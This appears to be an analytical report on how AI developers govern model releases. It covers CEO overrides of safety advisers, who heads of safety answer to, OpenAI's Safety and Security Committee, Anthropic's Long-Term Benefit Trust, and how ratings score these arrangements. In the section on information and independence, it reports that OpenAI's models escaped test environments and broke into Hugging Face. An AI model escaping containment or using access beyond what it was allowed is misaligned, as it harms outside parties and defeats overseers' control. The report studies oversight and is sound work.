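Chief executives may also know things that a safety team doesn't, such as that a competitor is about to release a similar model or that a government has asked for a delay. Refusing a release can sometimes make things worse. Suppose users have found a way around the protections on a public model, and its replacement fixes the problem but is slightly better at biology. A safety team that looked only at the replacement might block it and leave the more dangerous product in use.

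The chief executive's wider knowledge seems to be the best argument against a veto, but it is mainly a reason to brief the safety team properly. OpenAI already expects its Safety Advisory Group to consider the risk from other developers' models when judging whether safeguards suffice. It could also ask the group to compare a new model with the one it replaces. Much of what only the chief executive knows is likely to concern the benefits of launching, which have little bearing on whether the safeguards work.

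The argument from speed is weaker. A committee could sit on a decision for weeks, and OpenAI presumably bans filibustering to prevent that. But a time limit would work just as well, for example by letting leadership go ahead if the SAG had not refused within ten days. OpenAI also has a fast track through which the group can review an urgent danger. Decisions that have to be made within minutes are usually decisions to stop, not to launch. OpenAI's system for research models can halt their output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞.

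These arguments support letting only the chief executive launch a model, but they offer much weaker support for letting the chief executive do so after the company's own experts have found the model's safeguards inadequate.

Chief executives sometimes choose caution. OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns (CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models in November 2026 (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). But a veto matters when the chief executive and the safety staff disagree, and these decisions don't show whether the staff could have stopped a release that the chief executive wanted.

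A veto might also change how safety staff behave. Advisers lose little by objecting when they can't block anything, but once they can block a launch, they may come under pressure to object less often, and the chief executive will care much more about who they are. This is a particular problem for the Future of Life Institute's advice to OpenAI. If the company removed the override but let leadership go on choosing the SAG's members every year, an unhappy chief executive could wait and replace members at the next round of appointments. For the veto to have much effect, someone else would have to appoint the members, or they would need longer terms and protection from removal.

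A company unwilling to go that far could keep the override but make it harder to use. It could require the chief executive to give written reasons and inform the board before the launch, while directors could still stop it. OpenAI already promises to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions, but it does not specifically promise to disclose when leadership has rejected the SAG's advice. If it did, raters could count the overrides instead of guessing the SAG's influence from an organisation chart.

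## Whom does the head of safety answer to?

A head of safety who can't veto a release has to persuade somebody, usually their boss, to stop or delay it. Their boss generally sets their pay, decides which of their projects come first, and can keep them out of a meeting with the board, and could use these powers to retaliate if they argue against a launch.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes how a dispute over delaying a release might go. A company has promised a model to customers and reserved the computing power to run it. The safety team wants more testing, the sales team wants the release, and the finance chief expects a shortfall in the quarter's revenue. Sharma, who advises on AI standards, asks whether a decision to delay could stand if the chief executive objected. That depends partly on who has formal power over the release and partly on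 whether anyone above the chief executive would hear about the dispute.

### Three possible bosses

The head of safety can work under the executive in charge of building the models. Safety staff then hear about a new model early, when it is still easy to change, and their boss understands the technical arguments. But the boss probably also has to release the model on time, and decides which warnings to pass on. Amazon's framework would make it harder for such a boss to hide a bad test result. When a test shows that a model has crossed a danger threshold, the testers must tell the senior vice president whose team developed it, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers, according to Stelling and colleagues.

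A head of safety who reports to the chief executive has the same rank as the people who build and sell the models, and doesn't need their permission to object. The chief executive can also settle disputes between them quickly. But the chief executive is responsible for revenue too, and if they badly want to launch a model, the head of safety may have no one else to appeal to.

A head of safety who reports to the board, or to one of its committees, can be hired, paid and dismissed by someone outside management, so managers have fewer ways to punish an unwelcome warning. But directors usually meet only a few times a year, so they are badly placed to decide whether a test should get more computing power this week. Managers may also come to see the head of safety as the board's inspector and share less information with that person.

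These powers can be divided. The head of safety could take daily direction from the chief executive, while the board sets their pay, must consent to their dismissal, and meets them regularly without other managers present. This seems the most sensible arrangement for an AI company, because a head of safety needs managers' cooperation every day but protection from them only occasionally. None of the five leading developers' safety frameworks describes such an arrangement.

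### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer

Anthropic sets out the duties of its Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in some detail but does not say whom the officer answers to. The RSO approves models, proposes changes to the safety policy, interprets it, checks major contracts against it, and handles reports of violations.

That last duty is awkward because a complaint might concern something the RSO approved. Anthropic therefore gives staff more than one person to complain to, including at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. If the complaint is about the RSO, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board also gets a quarterly update on all complaints and prompt notice of any that Anthropic has substantiated and that involve a material safety risk.

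These rules protect staff from a careless RSO but do much less to protect the RSO from the chief executive. The policy does not guarantee that a complaint about the chief executive will go straight to a director, so the board might first hear of it in the next quarterly update. It also does not specify which director should receive complaints about the RSO. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before selling shares to the public, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on the board, and its president, Daniela Amodei, chairs it. The rule would let either of them receive those complaints, even though both are managers.

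The RSO probably has other ways to reach the board. An old job ad for a risk manager on Anthropic's responsible scaling team, reposted by The Rundown AI, lists helping the RSO brief executives and directors as one of the duties. The RSO also has at least one power that doesn't appear to need the chief executive's agreement. The RSO can judge that the public version of a risk report is significantly redacted, which affects whether outsiders must review the report.

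An RSO's personal standing may matter more than these rules. Jared Kaplan, who became RSO in 2024, and his predecessor, Sam McCandlish, are both co-founders of Anthropic. The seven co-founders together control 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, so a chief executive would find it hard to intimidate one of them. But Kaplan was also Chief Science Officer, so he helped lead the research behind the models that the RSO approves. A future RSO who was an ordinary employee would avoid that conflict but depend far more on the written rules.

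Sharma reads the policy as giving the final decision on risk to the chief executive and the RSO together. Even on that reading, the RSO is an equal partner only if they can disagree with the chief executive without endangering their own position.

Anthropic went public in November 2026, as Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* The RSO's written duties had not changed by 2 December, when Anthropic still listed the July version of its policy as current. Going public could have affected who sets the RSO's pay. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors to set or recommend executive officers' pay, but it exempts companies in which one group holds most of the votes. Anthropic qualifies for the exemption, so it could leave the RSO's pay to the chief executive.

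### The other leading developers

Of the five leading developers, only Meta has a clear public reporting line, from the Director of Alignment and Risk to the Chief AI Officer. The director presumably spends most of their time on risk, as an executive risk officer should, but ranks below the person they may need to challenge. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has been senior enough but has also had another large job.

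OpenAI has separate heads for safety systems and for alignment, which is the work of making models pursue the aims their developers intend. Its *Preparedness Framework* does not say whom either head reports to. Accounts conflict on whether OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July, so outsiders can't be sure which safety teams the company has or who supervises them.

OpenAI could have its safety staff report to someone unusually independent. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, sits on the board of the nonprofit foundation but not on the board of the business, according to Stokel-Walker. Paul Christiano, also a director of the foundation, attends the business's board meetings as a non-voting observer. If the head of safety could take concerns directly to either of them, those concerns would reach a director with no duty to OpenAI's investors.

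Google DeepMind's framework names no senior safety officer. The Future of Life Institute wants the company to appoint an executive risk officer but does not specify whom the officer should answer to. An officer who answered to the head of model development might be no more independent than Meta's director. The institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

| Company | Senior safety role | Answers to | SaferAI's mark for an executive risk officer |
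|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Officer | Policy does not say | 75% |
| OpenAI | Heads of safety systems and of alignment | Framework does not say | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | None named in its framework | Unclear | 0% |
| Meta | Director of Alignment and Risk | Chief AI Officer | 0% |
| xAI | None named | Unclear | 0% |

### What SaferAI's marks reward

Nine of the twelve companies in SaferAI's study score 0% for having an executive risk officer, though Meta's zero, like its other marks, may be out of date. Apart from Anthropic, only G42 and Cohere score above zero, with 25% each. G42 has a Chief Responsible AI Officer, while Cohere's chief executive delegates authority over risk to the chief scientist. Cohere's arrangement seems odd to reward, because a chief scientist normally leads the research that a risk officer is supposed to question.

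Doubt about whether Anthropic's RSO makes decisions or challenges them also lowered the company's score for naming the owners of its risks, which Stelling and colleagues put at only 50%. The current policy doesn't resolve that doubt, because the RSO still does both.

Anthropic could split the post, leaving approvals with a senior manager and giving oversight and complaints to someone else. But if both reported to the chief executive, the person handling oversight and complaints might not be much more independent.

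In explaining Anthropic's 75%, Stelling and colleagues cite the officer's duties but not who can dismiss the officer or set their pay. A company could probably earn a similar mark for an officer with the same duties who reported to the head of product.

### How warnings reach the board

SaferAI has a separate criterion for reporting risks to senior management and the board, on which OpenAI and Anthropic both score 75%. OpenAI earns its score for the reports that staff submit to the Safety Advisory Group, which is also made up of staff. At Anthropic, under the policy then in force, reports went first to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who then shared their decisions with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Neither company gets its score for sending evidence straight to directors, and in both, the people who might want to play down a warning could see it first.

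G42 scores 50% for promising to send test results to its risk committee and its top executives at least every six months. Amazon also scores 50%, while xAI and Cohere score 0%.

Naver's scores are the most uneven. It gets 90% for board oversight, because its board or a risk committee makes the final decision, but only 10% for reporting. Its directors may therefore decide on a model without a reliable way to learn about its problems.

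Anthropic has since made it harder for anyone to filter a warning. It now promises to show the complete risk report to at least 200 employees. That is about one in fifteen of its staff, based on the headcount of roughly 3,000 that Palazzolo's *Anthropic*, an organisation chart of the company, gives for May 2026. If a report goes to outside reviewers, they must receive it within a week of the board and the LTBT receiving it. Until July, everyone with regular clearance was entitled to the complete report, but they now get a version with minimal redactions because Anthropic wants to restrict its most sensitive information as it grows. Even so, a manager who removed a bad finding before the report reached the board would need many colleagues to stay silent.

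A head of safety also needs people who can collect the evidence. SaferAI checks whether each company has a central risk team that coordinates all its work on AI risk. It found that no company fully describes one. NVIDIA scores highest, at 50%, for teams with "the authority and expertise to intervene", although its framework doesn't specify their roles. Naver gets 25% for a working group, and Magic gets 10% for a team that runs tests. The other nine companies, including Anthropic, score 0%.

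Anthropic's score of zero shows the limits of grading only the framework. The job notice reposted by The Rundown AI describes a risk manager whose work would be much like that of a central risk team. The manager would identify, monitor and report the main risks to meeting Anthropic's safety commitments, and run drills to find weak points. These duties are narrower than coordinating all AI risks, so Anthropic might not deserve full marks, but it was evidently hiring someone to do at least part of a central team's work.

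### Could a scorecard grade the reporting line?

None of SaferAI's 65 criteria or the Future of Life Institute's 37 indicators grades the reporting line by itself. The institute's "reporting culture" indicator concerns whistleblowing. Its reviewers could still consider the reporting line under risk governance.

There is a reasonable case for leaving the reporting line out of a rating. A company can easily redraw its organisation chart without changing how anyone behaves, and a co-founder in a junior post may have more influence than a newcomer in a senior one. A rater could avoid much of this problem by asking who can dismiss the head of safety, who sets their pay, and when they last met directors without the chief executive. The institute's survey already has nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams, so the institute could easily add these.

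A rater could then compare the answers with other evidence. The best evidence would be a board committee charter that requires the committee to approve the appointment, pay and dismissal of the head of safety, because the company would have to break its own formal procedures to bypass the committee.

Securities filings are also valuable because companies face legal penalties for misleading investors. But they mostly cover the top of a company, and the head of AI safety at Meta or Google may be too junior to appear in them. Even a long filing can leave basic questions open. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

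Organisation charts compiled by journalists cover lower levels of the hierarchy. Palazzolo's chart includes 64 people at Anthropic, among them managers, directors and members of an independent oversight body. Such charts go out of date quickly, especially at a company that had only about 300 employees at the end of 2023.

Job notices can reveal working relationships that a company never meant to announce, such as who prepares the RSO's briefings for the board. They describe what the company wanted when it was hiring, so a rater would have to check that the post still exists and that someone filled it.

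## What can a board safety committee do?

A warning that reaches the board is useful only if the directors can act on it. A strong safety committee can delay or reverse a release without management's agreement. Its members don't work for the company and have little to lose if a launch is delayed. It can get evidence and advice from people whom management does not supervise. It also has to meet before a release, because a committee that meets once a quarter might otherwise first hear about a model after it is released.

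These features depend on each other. Independent directors with full power to stop a launch will probably approve it if they have read only a summary written by the people who want to launch.

Of the five leading developers, only OpenAI has a board committee that clearly holds power over releases. Anthropic relies mainly on a group of outside trustees who choose most of its directors.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

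OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in May 2024. Its first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, whose decisions it would have to review. Altman left the committee that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were then fellow directors Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman.

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of two states made the committee's powers a condition of letting the plan go ahead. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) set out similar terms:

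- The SSC remains a committee of the nonprofit foundation, which appoints the directors of the business and can remove them.
- It can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even when a model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the board of the business. The chair can attend all the business's board and committee meetings, and receives whatever information its directors receive.
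- On safety and security, directors of the business may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.

The SSC can halt a release even if the thresholds would allow it. This power is valuable because thresholds cover only dangers that someone anticipated. A model might pass every test for biology and hacking but turn out to be alarmingly good at manipulating its users. The SSC could halt its release without first showing that OpenAI had broken a rule.

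The California agreement also requires a contract between the foundation and the business that gives the SSC "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security. This could be much stronger than the committee's power under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* to reverse decisions that leadership has already made. If the business needs the committee's consent before each release, the SSC has a much broader deployment veto than Anthropic's directors and trustees have. If "effective" means only that the committee can always step in, it can still only reverse decisions. OpenAI had to give the contract to California's attorney general but has not published it, and Not For Private Gain could not establish which actions it covers.

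Neither attorney general explicitly required the committee to meet before a release, though it seems to do so anyway. In May 2026, Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said it had caused delays on many other occasions by asking for more data before its final review, and that nobody had pushed back.

The chair's statement that the committee has delayed models is better evidence than a promise in a framework, although the chair is describing their own committee and outsiders don't know which models it delayed or why. The statement weakens a criticism by Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen. He called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

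#### Information and independence

Kolter, the chair, is entitled to the information that the business's directors receive, so managers who keep a problem from the directors can also keep it from Kolter. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, after earlier escapes from their test environments. Not For Private Gain could not find out whether anyone had told the SSC about those earlier escapes.

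The members of the SSC are part-time directors, so they probably depend heavily on reports from the people they oversee. The committee could reduce this dependence by having its own analysts, and the foundation appears to have the means to get them. Under the California agreement, the business must provide the foundation with the staff and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides. But *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the foundation has any staff dedicated to overseeing the business.

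Only the committee's chair has to stay off the business's board. The other members can sit on both boards, as nearly all the foundation's directors do. The resulting conflict should be smaller on safety matters, where directors may consider only the mission and so have much the same duty in both roles. However, OpenAI has not publicly defined "safety and security", so a director might see a dangerous test result as a safety matter but the proposed two-week delay as a commercial one.

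The agreement also requires yearly training for directors who sit on both boards, so that they understand their duties are to the mission. The business's own chief compliance officer helps provide the training.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) can influence most releases only indirectly, by choosing directors. The share of the board that its trustees elect has grown over time. The original plan was that they would elect one of five directors at first, then two, and eventually three (*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

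*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports from the company's final prospectus that the trustees now elect four of the seven directors. One of those four seats requires an additional approval. If that approval has to come from outside the trust, the trustees can freely fill only three seats, which is not a majority. Shareholders fill the other three seats by a general vote, which the co-founders control through their 50.1% share.

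The trustees have not always used their power. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, shortly before the company went public. Jay Kreps had resigned from one of the trust's seats in May, and more than four months later the trustees had not named a replacement. By leaving the seat empty, they gave up their majority on the board, which then had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could normally break a tie.

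The trustees are well protected from management. They serve one-year terms, renewable without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote. They have to notify a committee of Anthropic's board in advance, but Zinner does not mention any right for the board to refuse. A trustee who annoys the chief executive therefore needs only the other trustees' support to stay on, unlike members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, who depend on the company's leadership.

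It is less clear whether the trustees know enough about AI. Anthropic's securities filing lists AI safety among the trust's areas of expertise, along with national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust's recent appointees include Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, and Chris Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, October 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

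That may not matter much for choosing directors. One of the trust's choices, Vas Narasimhan, runs the drug company Novartis and has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, according to Anthropic. Someone with that background should be used to holding a product back until an outsider is satisfied. Judging whether a test for deceptive behaviour is sound requires different knowledge. The trustees can request an outside review of a risk report to make up for that gap.

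#### What the trustees can block

The trustees learn of ordinary decisions about risk reports but have no clear right to block them. They can try to persuade the directors and, if that fails, replace the directors they elected, but a model could easily be on sale before they finish.

The exception is that both the board and the trust must approve a release that Anthropic justifies largely by the risk competitors already pose. A veto makes sense here because every company in a race can make the same argument about the others. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could lead the whole industry to lower its standards. Requiring the trust's approval also adds a different point of view, since Anthropic's directors must consider shareholders' financial interests and the trustees have no financial stake in the decision.

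The trust also gets advance notice of some major decisions. According to loops, these include transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of the company's shares. Notice gives the trustees time to act through their directors, but no right to veto the decision. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, reported in October that the trust could block important decisions but that its governing terms remained undisclosed.

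### How permanent are these powers?

A committee that can stop a release isn't much use if the company can abolish it first. OpenAI must notify California's attorney general before making material changes to the SSC's authority, and its agreement with the attorney general can end only if both consent in writing. This gives the committee some protection from OpenAI's management but makes it dependent on the attorney general. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a reasonable price, a critic quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if the company asked to change the agreement.

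The foundation could also give up control voluntarily. Its power to appoint the business's directors comes from a special class of shares, and the California agreement lets the foundation's board decide whether to give them up. The few directors who sit only on the foundation's board could not prevent this by themselves.

The people who can override Anthropic's trust appear to have changed. Fortune reported in June 2026 that a supermajority of investors could terminate the trust. The company's October filing created a class of shares, with votes on limited matters, for employees other than the co-founders. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

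If that is right, a chief executive who wanted to remove the trustees would need support from other founders and the staff. This seems safer than leaving the decision to investors, who are further from the work and presumably care more about their returns. But many employees also have a financial interest in the company, and might not side with a trust that was delaying a valuable product.

### The boards above Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

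Outsiders know much less about how directors oversee AI at the other three developers. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet and xAI is now part of SpaceX, so the boards responsible for them also supervise much larger businesses, which in SpaceX's case include rockets and satellites. Alphabet's directors may never discuss an individual model unless someone brings it to them.

Boards of large companies usually have an audit or risk committee, which could ask about AI. But a general duty to oversee risk does not oblige directors to review a model before its release. In SaferAI's July 2025 assessment, none of the three developers received credit for a board committee that oversees risk decisions.

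Adding such a committee might achieve less at companies where one or two people control most of the shareholder votes. Mark Zuckerberg has that control at Meta and is also its chief executive. A director who blocked a release against his wishes could lose their seat at the next election. Elon Musk is in a similar position at SpaceX. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet, though neither is its chief executive. For a committee at any of these companies to be independent, its members would need some protection from the shareholders who elect them, such as fixed terms or appointment by an outside body.

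### Two designs with almost the same mark

SaferAI divides its oversight mark equally between a board committee and a governing body outside the board. These are the July 2025 marks, which the Future of Life Institute published:

| Company | Board committee | Other governing bodies | Oversight overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | 75% | 50% |
| OpenAI | 90% | 0% | 45% |
| Google DeepMind | 0% | 50% | 25% |
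| Meta | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI earns almost all the available credit for its committee and none for anything else. Anthropic gets most of its credit for the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). Oversight makes up 5% of SaferAI's overall score, so the difference between the two companies' oversight scores accounts for only a quarter of a percentage point in their overall scores.

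If a worrying test result arrived on the Friday before a planned Monday launch, OpenAI's committee could meet over the weekend and halt the release. Anthropic's trustees would have to call the directors and try to convince them, unless the company was relying on the argument about competitors.

The trust is better suited to a problem that builds slowly. If a chief executive kept taking slightly larger risks, each with a plausible reason, no single release might seem bad enough to stop. The trustees could then choose more sceptical directors, who could eventually replace the chief executive.

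A company could have both kinds of oversight, and would score 82.5% if it matched OpenAI's mark for the committee and Anthropic's for the other body. OpenAI arguably has both already, because its foundation can appoint and remove every director of the business, while Anthropic's trust elects only four of seven. SaferAI's zero for other governing bodies probably reflects omissions from OpenAI's framework. Anthropic's trust is still more independent, because its trustees are separate from the directors they elect, while most of the foundation's directors would have to oversee themselves.

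The restructuring has also made OpenAI harder to classify. The SSC is a committee of the foundation's board, but for the business that makes the models, it is a governing body outside the board. If SaferAI moved its 90% score from one criterion to the other, OpenAI's total would stay the same. If it gave 90% under both, the total would double to 90%, although the committee would have no more power than before.

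SaferAI most likely based Google DeepMind's 50% score on the three councils that the company's framework no longer names. It seems to have also based the company's 90% score for an advisory committee on these councils, so it may have counted them twice. A body can both advise and oversee, but it probably can't independently review a decision it helped shape.

### What legal form adds

The Future of Life Institute's indicator on company structure and mandate is broader than SaferAI's oversight criteria. A rater using it would look at who owns the company, what its charter requires, and what duties its directors have, as well as any committees.

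Anthropic and the OpenAI business are both public benefit corporations. Directors of this type of for-profit company must consider a stated public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. This legal form does not by itself give safety staff any power. Anthropic says the form allows directors to weigh the public interest against profit but does not make them directly accountable to the public. It created the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) partly for that reason.

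On paper, OpenAI has a stricter rule than Anthropic about what directors may consider in safety decisions. Anthropic's directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and its public purpose, so they could lawfully give some weight to lost revenue when deciding whether to delay a model. OpenAI's directors may not consider shareholders' interests at all on questions of safety or security.

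OpenAI's commitments are also easier for an outsider to enforce. Disputes under the California agreement go to a court in San Francisco. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

The institute's panel nevertheless gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability and OpenAI a C. Most of that domain concerns whistleblowing, so the gap may have little to do with legal structure. The panel may also have thought that Anthropic's separate trustees mattered more than OpenAI's stricter rule. Its evidence dates from before Anthropic's founders received their 50.1% of the general vote and before Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's foundation, so the panel could reasonably grade both companies differently in the next edition.

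A strict duty can be hard to check. Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI "compliant" on the SSC's power to halt releases, because Kolter had testified to using it. On the duty to consider only the mission, it rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant", citing the Hugging Face incident among others. But a bad outcome doesn't prove that directors were thinking about money. They could say that releasing a model quickly served the mission because people would benefit sooner, and an outsider would struggle to show that they had another motive. A rater can more easily find out whether a committee met before a launch, what evidence it saw, and whether it asked for a delay.

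## Do ratings and laws check the money and staff behind the authority?

When OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee delays a release by asking for more data, producing that data takes researchers, money and computing power that a product team may also want.

Neither SaferAI nor the Future of Life Institute has an indicator for a protected budget. The companies that mention resources in their safety frameworks mostly promise "sufficient" ones, and outsiders can't check whether they keep that promise. The European Union's code of practice calls for companies to allocate resources as well as responsibilities, while the main American state laws only require companies to describe how they govern themselves.

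### What the scorecards ask

SaferAI comes closest to grading a budget, with its criterion for an "executive risk officer with sufficient resources". The marks seem to depend mostly on whether the officer exists, rather than on whether the resources are sufficient. In explaining Anthropic's high mark, Stelling and colleagues quote the Responsible Scaling Officer's duty to oversee "the allocation of sufficient resources", but they had no figures to judge whether the resources were sufficient. They gave G42 and Cohere partial credit for their equivalent posts without mentioning resources. A company could probably score well by describing the post carefully, even if the officer had only one assistant.

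The Future of Life Institute asks a more useful question in its company survey. It invites each company to name its technical safety teams, describe their work, and estimate how many full-time researchers and engineers they have. Companies should count each person once, under their main team, and separate immediate product safety, such as blocking prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules, from longer-term research.

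Five companies returned the 2026 survey, but only Z.ai gave a number.

| Company | Safety teams it named | Technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Safety Center | "10+" |
| OpenAI | Safety systems and alignment, with eight subteams and projects | No number |
| Anthropic | Alignment science, interpretability, frontier red team, safeguards "and more" | No number |
| Meta | A preparedness, red-teaming and alignment team; an AI security team | No number |
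| Google DeepMind | No published answer | No published answer |

Z.ai's figure covers only immediate product safety. It doesn't show whether anyone there studies longer-term problems, such as models that deceive their developers. It also doesn't include the company's total technical staff, so a reader can't work out what share works on safety.

Answering the question didn't obviously help Z.ai, which got a D- overall. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind gave no number and received the three highest grades. They may well have deserved those grades for other reasons, but a company with a small safety team has little reason to reveal the team's size if withholding it doesn't visibly lower the company's grade. The institute could change this by treating a missing number as a zero, much as SaferAI gives no credit for a practice that a framework leaves out.

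A panellist who wanted to know whether safety staff had enough resources would also have to piece the answer together from three parts of the Future of Life Institute's grading sheet. The sheet lists safety teams under "culture", next to whistleblowing channels and protection from retaliation. This is an odd place for them, because culture affects whether a tester feels able to report a problem, while the number of testers affects whether anyone finds it. The sheet puts Anthropic's and Meta's promises about resources under "advisory and challenge", and the European requirement for resources under "decision-making".

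Two indicators in another domain, existential safety, give some indirect evidence. They cover the safety research a company publishes and the help it gives to outside researchers, including funding and access to models. A company that publishes a lot of good safety research is presumably paying people to do it. But routine testing before a launch may never be published. A company could have fifty people publishing research on how models work internally and only two checking whether the next model could help someone make a weapon.

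The institute has no budget indicator, probably because it lacks the evidence for one. It says it chose indicators on which it could identify meaningful differences between companies. It can't assess what companies spend on protecting their models from theft, for example, because they rarely disclose it, so it looks at how they assess cybersecurity risks instead. Staffing and computing power are similarly hard to assess. Companies publish their decision procedures far more readily than their headcounts, which makes authority easier to grade than resources.

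### What companies promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) has a duty to oversee resources, but that could mean setting the safety budget or only monitoring how others set it. If the finance chief refused a request for more testers, the RSO might only be able to object.

Meta makes a more specific promise to its Director of Alignment and Risk, whose resources must be enough for "state-of-the-art risk mitigation and assessment". In its April 2026 framework, Meta also promises sufficient access and resources to an internal governance function that oversees product teams' compliance and reviews how the company manages risk.

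The phrase "state-of-the-art" gives outsiders a basis for judging Meta, because they can compare its published tests with those of its competitors. If those competitors ran controlled trials of whether a model helped novices with dangerous biology and Meta did not, Meta would need to explain why.

The Future of Life Institute records no similar promise in the frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI. This fits the findings of *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025), which compared five companies' frameworks with international risk management standards. The standards stress that a firm must give the work enough resources, but most of the frameworks were ambiguous on this or did not address it explicitly. Three of the researchers work at SaferAI, so their criticism is not entirely independent of SaferAI's ratings.

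### Why outsiders can't check "sufficient"

How much money and staff a safety team needs depends on its workload. Thirty testers might be plenty for a company that releases two models a year, but far too few for one that releases a new version every two weeks. Outsiders can count public releases, but they usually don't know how many models a company is testing internally or how long each test takes.

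It is also unclear who counts as safety staff. Some work, such as training a chatbot to give answers that people prefer, makes it both safer and more pleasant to use. A company could count everyone who does this work and report a large safety staff, even if nobody there looks for catastrophic risks. The institute's distinction between product safety and longer-term research helps, but companies still have to apply it honestly.

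Even when a company admits to skipping a test, outsiders can't easily tell whether it lacked the resources or thought the test unnecessary. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that, before releasing GPT-5.5, it had not tested versions trained to excel at dangerous tasks. It explained that it keeps the model's weights private, so it instead tested a version that does not refuse harmful requests. It did run the more demanding test for biology and hacking on a model whose weights it published. OpenAI's explanation is reasonable, but a company with too few testers could give the same one.

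One survey question, on how fully each company has put its safety framework into practice, might indirectly reveal a shortage. Google DeepMind answered that it had fully implemented its framework, and Anthropic and Meta answered that they had substantially implemented theirs. OpenAI chose "implementation in progress", about a year after publishing the current version of its framework. OpenAI may have had too few people working on it, or been stricter than the others about what counts as finished.

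### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI made the best-known attempt to put a figure on safety resources. In July 2023, it set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company promised to dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years.

OpenAI's 20% pledge was much more precise than "sufficient", but it covered only the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's capacity grew tenfold, the promised amount would be 2% of the new total.

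The pledge also didn't specify when the team would get the computing power. An even split over the four years would have given the team 5% of the 2023 total each year. But OpenAI could have provided very little for three years and still said it intended to keep its promise in the fourth.

In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Fortune reported the same month that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, and that its allocation had never come close to 20%. Fortune did not name its sources, but Leike's statement makes their account more credible.

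A group of US senators then asked OpenAI whether it would honour the commitment. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, replied in a public post that OpenAI was committed to allocating at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the whole company.

The new pledge covered safety work of any kind, whereas the original was only for research on controlling very advanced AI. If OpenAI counted the computing power it uses to screen millions of users' conversations for harmful content, it might reach 20% without giving its alignment researchers any more.

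OpenAI's 2026 survey response does not show whether it kept either promise. The response describes the company's safety teams but gives neither a headcount nor a share of computing power. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai also gave no share of computing power in their descriptions, although the question did not ask for one.

OpenAI disclosed some sums elsewhere in its response. Its nonprofit foundation has committed $25 billion to health and to technical work on making society resilient to AI. The technical work includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. In March 2026, the foundation promised to invest at least the first $1 billion within a year. OpenAI also has a $2 million grant programme for outside research on AI and mental health.

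The foundation's money is probably harder for product managers to divert than money in the business's own budget. But it would not necessarily help a head of safety at OpenAI who needed ten more testers before a launch. The response also doesn't include details of how the $25 billion will be split between health and AI resilience.

### What a better pledge would include

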